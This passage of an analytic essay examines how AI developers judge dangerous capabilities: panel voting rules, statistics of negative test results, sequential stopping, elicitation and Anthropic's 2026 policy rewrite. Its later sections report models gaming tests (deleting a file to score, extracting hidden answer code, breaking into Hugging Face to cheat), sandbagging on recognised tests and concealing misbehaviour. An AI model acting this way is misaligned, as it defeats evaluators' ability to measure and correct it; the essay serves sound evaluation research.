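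The delay matters because people form an impression early and interpret later facts to fit it. A reviewer who has just seen a model do very well on a cyberattack test may read an ambiguous red-team report as more alarming than it is. To prevent this, reviewers could rate each kind of evidence separately, using a question that Kahneman and colleagues suggest for company takeovers: leaving aside how important this topic is, how strongly does the evidence on it support one verdict or the other? Each reviewer would answer alone before the group discussed the ratings.

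Like staged testing, the procedure also starts with questions that could settle the matter on their own, and a decisive answer can end the discussion. For a new technology, for example, the first question is whether it works at all. A rule-out test could likewise come first in a capability review.

The method does not fix the weights, so the two reviewers in the opening example could agree on scores of 80 and 40 and still reach opposite verdicts. Kahneman and colleagues advise against explicit weights because executives reject them and because they leave no room for factors that interact. The first reason is about what people will accept, and the studies of experts and formulas suggest that leaving out explicit weights may reduce accuracy. The second reason is stronger in AI evaluation, where one missing ability can make several others harmless.

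Dozens of studies show that structured interviews lead to more accurate hiring decisions than unstructured ones, but there is little evidence that structure improves other kinds of decisions. Kahneman and colleagues describe a venture capital firm whose staff believed that a structured method had improved several investments, and they expected quantitative results to take years. Judgements about dangerous capabilities may be impossible to check this way, because they may never have a visible outcome.

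### How often would another panel disagree?

Developers can measure disagreement without knowing which verdict is right. An organisation can run what Kahneman and colleagues call a "noise audit", in which it gives the same case to several professionals who do the same job and compares their answers. The answers often differ by 50 per cent or more, even among very experienced people. No AI developer appears to have published such an audit of its capability decisions, so there is no good estimate of how often a different panel would reach a different verdict on the same report.

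If reviewers judge independently, panels decide by majority, and each reviewer has the same chance of calling a particular model dangerous, a simple calculation shows where to expect opposite verdicts.

| Chance that a reviewer says "dangerous" | Two single reviewers disagree | Two panels of three disagree | Two panels of nine disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 1% | Less than 0.1% |
| 70% | 42% | 34% | 18% |
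| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Panels give consistent verdicts on clear cases but help much less with borderline ones, such as models near a capability threshold. A developer could find that its reviewers agree almost perfectly on most models and still have a poor procedure for the few that matter, so an audit should use reports on models near the threshold.

Agreement within a panel is not evidence that a second panel would reach the same verdict. If everyone adopts the view of whoever speaks first, a panel of nine will always be unanimous but no more consistent than one reviewer. In the middle row of the table, two such panels would disagree 42 per cent of the time instead of 18 per cent. Collecting independent ratings before the discussion reduces the first speaker's influence and records how much the reviewers differed.

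### The doctrinal paradox

Even if every reviewer has a settled opinion, a panel needs a rule for combining them. In *The One and the Many* (1993), Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager analysed this problem for courts with several judges. In their example, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. A majority of the judges may accept each point while a different majority finds the defendant not liable. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox.

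The same can happen with a capability threshold. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, requires both that a model's help be meaningful to novices and that it go beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. Three reviewers might judge a model as follows.

| Reviewer | Meaningful help? | Beyond the 2021 tools? | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
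| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The model is over the threshold if the panel votes on each condition and draws the conclusion from the results, but not if it votes directly on the overall verdict. Each reviewer is consistent and holds the same opinions in both votes.

The direction reverses when either of two conditions is enough, as with the two routes to OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity.

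| Reviewer | Automates operations? | Automates discovery and exploitation? | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

In this case, the panel clears the model if it votes on each condition but finds the model over the threshold if it votes on the verdict. Whether a panel should vote on the conditions or the verdict therefore depends on the threat model, as does the choice between the all-flags and any-flag rules.

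Panels can run into this problem without holding a formal vote. In the biology example, a chair who sums up the discussion point by point will report that most members think the help is meaningful and most think it goes beyond older tools, and will conclude that the model is over the threshold. If the chair instead asks each member for a verdict, two of the three will say it is not.

Staged reviews tend to favour the point-by-point result. Suppose the panel decides by majority that the help is meaningful and treats this as closed. Reviewer C disagreed but now has to accept it. Since C also believes that the help goes beyond the 2021 tools, C has to conclude that the model is over the threshold. This creates a two-to-one majority for that conclusion and reverses the panel's verdict with no new evidence.

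Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. They considered rules that turn the members' yes-or-no opinions on several connected questions into a collective answer to each. No such rule can guarantee complete and consistent answers if it must also accept every consistent set of opinions, give all members equal influence and decide every question in the same way from the members' opinions on that question alone.

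Any voting rule a panel chooses therefore has a drawback. If the panel votes on the conditions, the overall verdict follows from those votes and is not itself voted on. If it votes only on the verdict, it gives no collective answer on the conditions. If it requires unanimity on every question, some questions will have no answer and the developer will need a default.

Reviewers can reduce the problem by giving probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose that in the biology example each "yes" means 90 per cent and each "no" means 30 per cent, and that the two conditions are independent. The average for each condition is 70 per cent, which gives a 49 per cent chance that both hold. If each reviewer first multiplies their own two figures, the average chance is 45 per cent. The results differ by only four percentage points, and either would be high enough to require safeguards under a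 precautionary policy.

### Which vote finds the truth more often?

Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Democratic answers to complex questions* (2006), compared voting on each condition with voting on the verdict, assuming that there is a correct answer and that each member is more likely than not to get each condition right. Voting on the conditions is always better if the group wants the right verdict for the right reasons. If only the verdict matters, voting on the conditions is usually better, but voting on the verdict is more reliable in some cases.

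The following calculation uses the same approach. Three reviewers each judge each condition correctly 80 per cent of the time, and all their errors are independent. The harmless models in the first two rows and the dangerous models in the last two each meet one of the two conditions.

| Threat | Vote on | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions necessary | Each condition | 20% | 9% |
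| Both conditions necessary | Overall verdict | 30% | 7% |
| Either condition sufficient | Each condition | 9% | 20% |
| Either condition sufficient | Overall verdict | 7% | 30% |

When both conditions are necessary, having reviewers vote on each condition catches more dangerous models than having them vote on the verdict. Among 100 dangerous and 900 harmless models, it prevents about 10 misses and causes about 22 more false alarms. Voting on the verdict would be right more often, but most developers consider a miss more than twice as bad as a false alarm, so they should prefer voting on the conditions.

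This advantage grows with the number of conditions. If an attack requires five abilities, reviewers of the same quality would catch 58 per cent of dangerous models by voting on each ability, but only 25 per cent by voting on the verdict. A reviewer who is wrong about any one ability will usually clear a dangerous model, but a majority vote on each ability can correct individual mistakes.

When either condition is enough, a vote on the verdict misses slightly fewer dangerous models but causes many more false alarms. It can also leave the developer without a reason for its decision. In the cybersecurity example, the panel finds that the model is over the threshold, but for each ability that could have put it there, a majority says the model lacks it. The developer then has to choose safeguards without knowing which ability to guard against.

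### Thresholds agreed before testing

Developers can prevent some of these disagreements by deciding what will count as dangerous before they have any results. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends agreeing on clear capability thresholds while designing the evaluation, because disputes at that point are far less harmful than disputes over the final assessment. In one of its examples, a decision-maker worries that software developers working at critical infrastructure might attack it. The threshold is crossed if an AI system can write code that spreads through the network and causes damage in 10 per cent of attempts.

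Someone still has to choose the 10 per cent figure, and reviewers may disagree about it as strongly as they would about a verdict. But at the design stage nobody knows whether the next model will fall above or below it, so it is harder to choose a figure that produces a convenient answer. The paper bases its recommendation on practical experience and reasoning, and leaves experimental tests of its guidelines to future work.

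Reviewers who can reinterpret results afterwards may change a procedure substantially without noticing. Suppose evaluators use three independent tests under the any-flag rule, each with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. They would miss 2.7 per cent of dangerous models. If the reviewers find a reason to discount the flag whenever only one test flags a model, they in effect require two flags, and they miss 21.6 per cent of dangerous models, eight times as many. False alarms fall from 14 per cent to less than 1 per cent, so each decision to discount a flag may look reasonable, and most will be correct if dangerous models are rare.

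A published number also makes it easier to see when a developer changes its standard. The forum comment *My reading of Anthropic's ARA threshold, which nobody has yet contradicted* accuses Anthropic of changing an early threshold for autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself and acquire resources without human help. According to the comment, Anthropic's policy treated success on half the tasks as a binding threshold, but a later evaluation report called the same score a "yellow line", meaning only a warning. The commenter thought that the original figure might well have been too low, but that Anthropic should have raised it formally.

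The accusation also shows that a numerical threshold can still need interpretation. The commenter thought that, read literally, the score defined the dangerous level itself, but assumed Anthropic had meant it as a safety margin well below that level. Two careful readers could have disagreed about what the threshold meant even if they agreed on the model's score.

### Faulty tests

The case for discretion is clearest when a test does not measure what its designers intended. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* gives several examples. In one debugging task, a model had to produce output that matched the contents of a file. It deleted the file, produced no output, and got an almost perfect score. In a cybersecurity task, a model gave the correct answer without examining the file that contained it, apparently because it had seen the problem in training. A reviewer who read only the scores would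 overestimate both models' abilities.

Tests can also understate a model's abilities. Some evaluators cut off internet access for safety, although many real attackers would have it. A test without partial credit gives zero to a model that completes 90 per cent of a task and fails at the end, even though a human accomplice might be able to finish it.

A fixed threshold gives the wrong answer in all these cases unless somebody is allowed to question the test. But reviewers have a stronger motive to look for faults in a test that flags a model than in one that clears it, especially if a release date is near. If they examine only tests that flag a model, nearly all their corrections will favour release. They could avoid this by checking the same proportion of successes and failures on every test, and by deciding whether the test is sound before they learn the model's total score.

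When reviewers find that a threshold is out of date, they can revise it for all later models instead of making an exception for one. Similarly, Kuncel and colleagues argue that if circumstances change, an employer would do better to put an expert's new weights into the hiring formula than to let the expert judge each candidate freely. Nobody has tested this for AI models, but it would keep most of the consistency of a formula while letting experts update it.

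### The argument over Anthropic's 2026 policy

Critics and defenders of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite often argue about different kinds of fixed rules. A developer can fix in advance the level of capability that counts as dangerous, the test scores that show a model has reached it, or the safeguards that must follow. Anthropic had already dropped fixed test scores in October 2024. The main change in 2026 was that the company no longer promised to pause if it could not put specified safeguards in place.

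Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that a rigid commitment helps prevent wrong decisions if its drafters predicted the future correctly, but otherwise makes it harder to do the right thing. Staff may also work to satisfy only the letter of a requirement they consider unreasonable. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that a model would cross early enough to prevent serious danger but late enough to persuade governments to act. His example is biology, where the evidence was still ambiguous more than nine months after Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards.

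Karnofsky's account also contains some of the best evidence for fixed commitments. He believes that without something like the old policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to attempts to bypass their biological safeguards. That work needed many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal. The effect on information security was more mixed. The policy led the company to concentrate on a few prominent measures, such as limits on outgoing data, and he worries that it neglected many smaller improvements.

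The next level of safeguards was much more demanding. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build the required protections in that time without something close to a pause in development. He felt this put pressure on the company's risk assessment. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences would be so burdensome.

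This is a serious objection to fixed consequences, but it does not favour discretion in judging capabilities. The prospect of a burdensome consequence can distort a verdict only if the people deciding have room for judgement, as those at Anthropic did after October 2024. Clearer thresholds would reduce that room, and so would giving the decision to people who would not be harmed by a pause. The 2026 policy instead makes an adverse finding less burdensome, which should reduce the temptation to avoid one but also means that the finding has less effect.

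Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), objects to this loss. He agrees with *TIME* that Anthropic dropped its flagship safety pledge, and he notes that arguments for safety have replaced the former safety levels. In a companion post on trust, he describes this as a change from specific commitments to aspirational goals. A reader can easily check whether a company has installed a listed safeguard, but two reviewers may disagree about whether an argument is strong.

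Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, were also critical at first but came to view the new policy more favourably. The old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not adopt similar ones. They doubted the company would ever have paused, and thought a promise with this exception would tempt it to argue that its own model added little to the danger from others. They prefer an honest account of what a company will do to a promise it will not keep. Their argument depends on a prediction about Anthropic's behaviour, so anyone who thinks the company would have kept its promise has less reason to accept it.

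The rewrite also changed one of the capability thresholds. As Williams and Freund describe, the old policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Once a model reached that threshold, the company had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy has a single threshold for automated research, based on a doubling in the pace of AI progress. A model that could automate the entry-level researcher's work without doubling the pace of progress would have met the old threshold in January 2026 but not the new one in March, on the same evidence.

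Anthropic had reason to think the higher threshold corresponds more closely to serious danger, and it announced the change publicly. But even a precisely worded threshold gives less protection than its wording suggests if the company can revise it whenever models come close to it.

Outsiders find a holistic judgement harder to check than a fixed rule. With a fixed rule, they can compare the reported score with the published threshold, although they still have to trust that the developer ran the test properly. To check a holistic judgement, they need the evidence and the reasoning behind it. Anthropic's new Risk Reports include more of both than it published before, but the company decides what to leave out. Williams and Freund object that it will effectively be "grading its own homework".

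## What does a negative result at one stage establish?

A negative result shows that a model rarely or never succeeded at one test under the conditions evaluators used. In an all-flags sequence, evaluators then clear the model and stop testing. They are right to do so only if the model made enough attempts at its full ability and causing the harm requires the ability tested.

How much a negative result should change an evaluator's mind depends on the test's error rates. The result multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, the odds fall to an eighth of what they were. A 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous falls to 1.4 per cent, but a 50 per cent chance falls only to 11 per cent. Evaluators seldom know these error rates, so they usually start with the simpler question of how often the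 model could succeed and still have produced this result.

### How many failures are enough

Suppose a model attempts a task 30 times and never succeeds. If its true success rate were 9.5 per cent, it would fail 30 times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. Evaluators can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 9.5 per cent. In general, the upper bound p after n independent failures solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

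| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Medical statisticians approximate this bound as 3/n, the "rule of three". Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AI safety tests and recommends that developers publish the bound instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful output. The bound is often high for expensive tests. Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten attempts at the 32-step network attack, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 26 per cent.

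Even a 1 per cent success rate can matter if attempts are quick and inexpensive. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at that rate has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The same rate is less worrying if each attempt takes months and expensive materials. Evaluators therefore need a threat model to choose which success rate to rule out.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the problem as a one-sided statistical test. Evaluators choose a threshold success rate and calculate the probability that a model with that rate would succeed no more often than the tested model did. If that probability is below 5 per cent, they conclude that the tested model's rate is below the threshold. For a threshold of 1 per cent, 30 failures in 30 attempts are far too few, because a model at the threshold would fail every time in 74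 per cent of such tests. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings came from tests too small to support the accompanying policy claims, though the models may still lack the capabilities.

Statistical power here is the chance that a test will show a capability to be below the threshold when it really is. With 299 trials, evaluators can establish a bound of 1 per cent only if the model never succeeds. A model with a true rate of 0.5 per cent would succeed at least once in 78 per cent of such tests, and evaluators could not then clear it. To allow for one success, they need 473 trials.

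Comparing two models takes far more data. Kaur calculates that evaluators need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent. Procedures that begin by comparing a new model with its predecessor may therefore miss a twofold difference in success rate if they use too few prompts.

All these figures hold only if the trials are independent. If a model attempts each of 30 tasks ten times, evaluators have 300 results, but attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The 300 results carry about as much information as 158 independent ones if the correlation within each task is 0.1, and only as much as 30 if it is 1. Kaur also treats a whole red-teaming campaign as one trial, because an expert who asks a hundred questions chooses each one based on the previous answers.

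Published results do not always allow this correction. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Without that number, a reader cannot calculate how often a user would receive a harmful response.

A developer that tests for several capabilities is more likely to wrongly conclude that one is absent. Suppose a model is exactly at the threshold for ten capabilities. Ten independent tests, each with a 5 per cent error rate, would produce at least one such error 40 per cent of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For ten capabilities, evaluators then need 528 failures instead of 299 to establish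 a bound of 1 per cent on each. The Simes correction ranks the results by strength and applies a looser limit to each successive one. On its own, the Simes correction establishes only that the model is below the threshold for at least one capability, not which one.

The correction matters for claims about individual capabilities. A developer does not need it if it releases a model only when every test shows the tested capability to be absent. If a capability is at its threshold, its own test will wrongly show it to be absent at most 5 per cent of the time, whatever the other tests find.

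### Stopping early within a test

Evaluators can often reach a verdict before running all the planned trials. The classic method is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. After each trial, evaluators update a likelihood ratio, and they stop when it reaches an upper or lower limit. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) gives the rule, and *Statistical Model Checking* (2010) gives Wald's formulas for the limits. If α is the permitted rate of false alarms and β the permitted rate of misses, the upper limit is (1 − β)/α and the lower limit is β/(1 − α).

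Suppose that dangerous models succeed in 10 per cent of attempts and harmless ones in 1 per cent, and that evaluators accept a 5 per cent error rate in each direction. After each attempt, they update the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the model is dangerous divided by their probability if it is harmless. The ratio starts at 1. Evaluators flag the model if the ratio reaches 19 and clear it if the ratio falls to 1/19. A success is ten times as likely from a dangerous model, so it multiplies the ratio by 10. A failure has a probability of 0.90 for a dangerous model and 0.99 for a harmless one, so it divides the ratio by 1.1.

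Evaluators clear a model that fails its first 31 attempts. If it succeeds once along the way, it has to fail 25 more times to be cleared. If it succeeds twice before its eighteenth failure, they flag it.

| Procedure | Average attempts, harmless model | Average attempts, dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of attempts | 61 | 61 |
| Sequential test | 40 | 24 |

Both procedures miss about 5 per cent of dangerous models and raise false alarms on about 2 per cent of harmless ones. The sequential test needs about a third fewer attempts to clear a harmless model, which is in line with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's finding of up to 40 per cent fewer on average when the capability is absent. A model that succeeds about 4 per cent of the time could keep the ratio between the limits for much longer. Evaluators therefore need to set a maximum number of attempts and a default verdict for when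 they reach it.

The rule for stopping has to be part of the test. Suppose evaluators plan 29 attempts, enough to rule out a 10 per cent success rate if the model fails every time. The model succeeds once, so they extend the test to 46 attempts, which allows one success. After a second success they extend it to 61 attempts, and after a third to 76. Each test is valid at the 5 per cent level on its own, but the whole procedure clears about 10 per cent of models whose true success rate is 10 per cent. *CELEUS* (2026) avoids this problem with "e-processes", running measures of evidence that evaluators can check after every observation without exceeding the stated error rate.

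Other methods stop testing when an estimate is precise enough, whether or not it settles the verdict. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents software from Britain's AI Security Institute that stops when the credible interval for the success rate, set at 97 per cent by default, is narrow enough. In nine trial settings with a target width of five percentage points, it would have avoided 57 to 97 per cent of the planned runs. It changed the average score by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

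When a model almost never succeeds, a short run of failures can give a misleadingly narrow range near zero, because a rare success may not have occurred yet. If the estimated rate is below 1 per cent, the software therefore multiplies the width of the range by five before comparing it with the target width. With a target of five percentage points, the range must be narrower than one point. The main validation did not test this safeguard, because the weakest model succeeded about 5 per cent of the time, but Pilditch tested it separately. He also warns that when the true rate is near zero, the ranges may contain it less often than they should.

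Stopping a test early avoids repeated measurements of the same ability. In a staged procedure, evaluators use the result of one test to decide whether to measure a different ability at all. A sequential test may establish, with a known error rate, that a model scores poorly on a biology quiz, but that error rate does not include the chance that the quiz score is a poor guide to the model's ability in laboratory work.

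Fixed-sequence testing is a statistical method for testing several claims in a predetermined order. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) uses it to decide how early a reasoning model can safely stop thinking. The researchers rank the candidate settings from cautious to aggressive, test each at the same error rate, and stop at the first they can't certify. Evaluators could likewise test the claims that a model succeeds less than 10, 5 and 1 per cent of the time, in that order. If the model failed all 100 attempts, they could accept the first two claims but would stop at the third.

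In fixed-sequence testing, any hypothesis after the stopping point remains unproven. Under the all-flags rule, by contrast, evaluators who stop at the first clean result treat the model as if it had also passed the later tests.

### Tests ordered by severity

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, by Bova, Di Stefano and Han, presents a theoretical model of the consequences of untested dangers. In the model, detection rates depend on the severity of the danger, and evaluators estimate a system's danger as the highest level they detect. The model assumes no false alarms, so this estimate can be too low but never too high.

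In the paper's examples, danger runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is usually 5. As AI systems improve, their true danger rises along this scale. The probability that evaluators never notice it has passed the threshold is e⁻ᴬ, where A is the area under the detection-rate curve between the threshold and the top of the scale. The table uses detection rates of 2 and 0.5 per unit of danger, which reproduce the paper's results. The two rows with no tests above level 6 apply the paper's formula to a more extreme case.

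| Tests | Threshold | Never noticed, high detection rate | Never noticed, low detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good at every level | 5 | Under 0.01% | 8% |
| Few above level 6 | 5 | 9% | 41% |
| None above level 6 | 5 | 14% | 61% |
| Few above level 6 | 8 | 82% | 82% |
| None above level 6 | 8 | 100% | 100% |

Good tests for moderate dangers barely help if the threshold is at a higher level of danger. In the last two rows, evaluators with excellent tests up to level 6 do no better than evaluators with mediocre ones.

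If evaluators put all their effort into testing for the most severe dangers, they have little idea how dangerous current systems are as those systems approach the threshold, so the eventual crossing takes them by surprise. The paper recommends dividing a limited budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests for worse dangers. It also describes how competition could weaken the tests for worse dangers. If developers fund tests generously at first and then cut back, their estimates of danger stay accurate until AI systems outgrow the early tests, and then suddenly become much too low.

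The formula assumes that a model's failure on severe tests is no evidence of how it will do on milder ones. Staged procedures rely on an inference from mild tests to severe ones, since evaluators who skip a severe test after the model fails a milder one assume that it would fail the severe one too. That is plausible if the mild test measures part of the severe task, but much less so if the tests cover different routes to harm. The paper's probabilities are illustrative, not estimates for any real set of tests. The researchers looked at evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, and concluded that they could not yet derive detection rates from such results.

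### Tests that can rule a capability out but not in

Most biological tests are rule-out tests, so a high score proves little. A model that answers hard questions about virology may still be unable to correct a failed experiment. Even if it can, a novice using it may not know what to ask, or may lack the manual skill to follow its answers. A trial in which novices succeed may still have used an easier organism or a better laboratory than an attacker would have. A sceptic can raise an objection like these to almost any positive result short of a complete attack.

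As the earlier arithmetic shows, one result of a test can be more informative than the other. Suppose a test flags 99 per cent of dangerous models, and a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous before the test. The share of harmless models that the test also flags then determines how strongly a flag suggests that the model is dangerous.

| Harmless models that the test does not flag | Chance of danger after no flag | Chance of danger after a flag |
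|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 52% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 18% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 11% |

As models improve, more of the harmless ones pass the test and are flagged, so the lower rows of the table apply. In the last row, a flag hardly changes the estimate. A negative result would still be reassuring, but few models now produce one.

Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how quickly this can happen. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024, and OpenAI used it to assess biological capabilities. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75 per cent on correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79 per cent for human experts with internet access.

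A negative result also applies only to the kind of user the test assumes. A model that cannot teach basic laboratory technique may still help the many people who have worked in a laboratory.

Once models pass every rule-out test, developers can write harder ones, which will probably be one-sided too, make a precautionary designation, or run a test whose positive result would convince sceptics. For biology, such a test might be a human uplift trial in which non-experts, some with AI and some without, try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. If the group with AI did much better, it would be hard to deny that the model helps. If both groups did well, the danger would be real but the model would have added little to it. Developers would have to agree beforehand on what success rate is alarming, and start early because the trial is slow and expensive. Without one, they may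 stay in what Anthropic described as a "zone of ambiguity" while the danger grows.

### Weak elicitation and models that recognise tests

More trials reduce the error due to chance, but they do not correct a test that consistently understates a model's ability. Suppose a model could succeed in 5 per cent of attempts with good tools and instructions, but succeeds in only 0.2 per cent with the evaluators' weaker set-up. The evaluators then have a 55 per cent chance of seeing no success in 299 trials. If that happens, their upper bound of 1 per cent is correct for their own set-up, but a better-equipped attacker could succeed five times as often as the bound allows.

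Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that puts an upper limit on how badly a model will score on a risk measure in actual use. Evaluators must choose the measure, build a proxy task, elicit the model's best performance on it, and extrapolate to real conditions. Statistical confidence covers only the results on the proxy task. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that evaluations cannot establish upper limits on capabilities. That conclusion is too strong when a model fails very simple prerequisites by a wide margin, but it is a fair warning when a model fails narrowly, because slightly better elicitation might change the result.

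Evaluators can check their elicitation with a positive control, a model already known to have the capability. If their procedure misses the capability in the control, a negative result on a new model means little. Kaur points out that they also need to know how often the procedure flags harmless models. If a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of harmless ones, one failed campaign reduces the odds of danger ninefold. If those rates are 90 and 85 per cent, five failed campaigns reduce the odds less than eightfold. Kaur says developers often build such reference models but rarely report these rates.

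A positive control is less informative if the new model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise, and the reference model may not have done so. The resulting error can affect every stage. Suppose one in ten dangerous models recognises tests and underperforms on all of them, while the tests always catch the others and never flag a harmless model. A model that starts with a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous will still have a 1.1 per cent chance after one or more clean results. This is an extreme case of the correlated errors discussed earlier. Kaur argues in terms of information that if a model adopts a single strategy for all tests, combining the results cannot reveal more than that strategy allows.

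### Cheating and the choice of scoring rule

Models can also get high scores without doing the task as intended. METR (2026) encountered this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human before the model's success rate falls to half. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

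METR had to decide how to score these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three. A developer with an indicative threshold of 40 hours would have cleared the model under the usual rule and flagged it under the other two.

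METR wanted to know whether the model could have completed the tasks honestly, and none of the rules settles this. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that it could not, which may understate its ability, while counting them as successes assumes that it could. Discarding them avoids both assumptions but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The Decoder reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's set take 16 hours or more.

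METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark results and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. METR had reached its earlier verdict on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in a similar way, by combining a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes with a judgement that the model's design, training and tools had not changed in ways critical to risk.

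The GPT-5.6 Sol verdict is probably sound, but it shows how much a joint assessment depends on the source of the other evidence. OpenAI supplied the benchmark results, and if the model had cheated on those tests too, the results could have been wrong in the same direction. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

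Cheating can be evidence of a dangerous capability. According to CSIS, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and obtained information that helped them cheat. An evaluator who only marked such an attempt as a failed task would discard evidence of a successful attack on a real company.

### What other evidence can reveal

A joint assessment can catch an error that affects only some of the evidence, but not one that makes all of it look reassuring.

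| Cause of a mistaken negative result | Could a joint assessment catch it? |
|---|---|
| Too few trials in one test | Yes, if other tests measure the same ability well |
| A test of something an attacker does not need | Yes, if other tests cover the relevant ability |
| Poor tools or prompts in one test | Yes, if another team gets better results from the model |
| The same weak elicitation in every test | No, unless evidence from actual use contradicts the tests |
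| Cheating scored as failure | Yes, if reviewers read the records of the attempts |
| Underperformance in recognisable tests | Sometimes, if the model behaves differently in ordinary use |
| Underperformance wherever evaluators are watching | No |

Reviewers can catch these errors only if the evidence exists, and it may not if an all-flags sequence stopped early. Evaluators who apply the any-flag rule run the later tests anyway, so they can catch many of the errors that a joint assessment would. Reviewers can also notice a suspicious pattern when no single test has raised a flag, such as a model doing well at everyday programming but badly on a test of closely related skills.

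The most useful evidence about underperformance may come from outside the tests. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI's monitoring of its internal use of the model had also found attempts to conceal misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that this behaviour was easy to see, because that suggested OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour.

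If future models show much less misbehavior, METR might become more worried, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. This negative result could mean either that the models misbehave less or that they hide it better. METR says that outside evaluators cannot tell which explanation is right from ordinary pre-release tests, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

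## What do the published decisions show?

Developers announce most of their decisions in system cards, the reports on tests and safeguards published with each model. Of the six decisions in the table, only the finding that GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold was based on a demonstration of the dangerous capability itself. Three other models got stronger safeguards because the developer could not rule out the capability, and Anthropic cleared the remaining two while admitting doubt.

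| Model and date | Capability | Verdict | What carried the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Biological weapons | Treated as over the threshold | Anthropic could not rule it out |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons | Treated as "High" | Small gains on models already near the threshold |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Cyberattacks | Treated as "High" | Flags on all three tests, so OpenAI could not rule it out |
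| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Automated AI research | Below the threshold | A partly subjective judgement |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Below the threshold, with some uncertainty | Weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying |
| GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | Cyberattacks | "Cannot rule out", then "Critical" | Working attacks on well-protected software |

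### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers ten kinds of biological evaluation, including knowledge questions, virology problems, expert red-teaming and a human uplift trial. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists such a trial only for Anthropic. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

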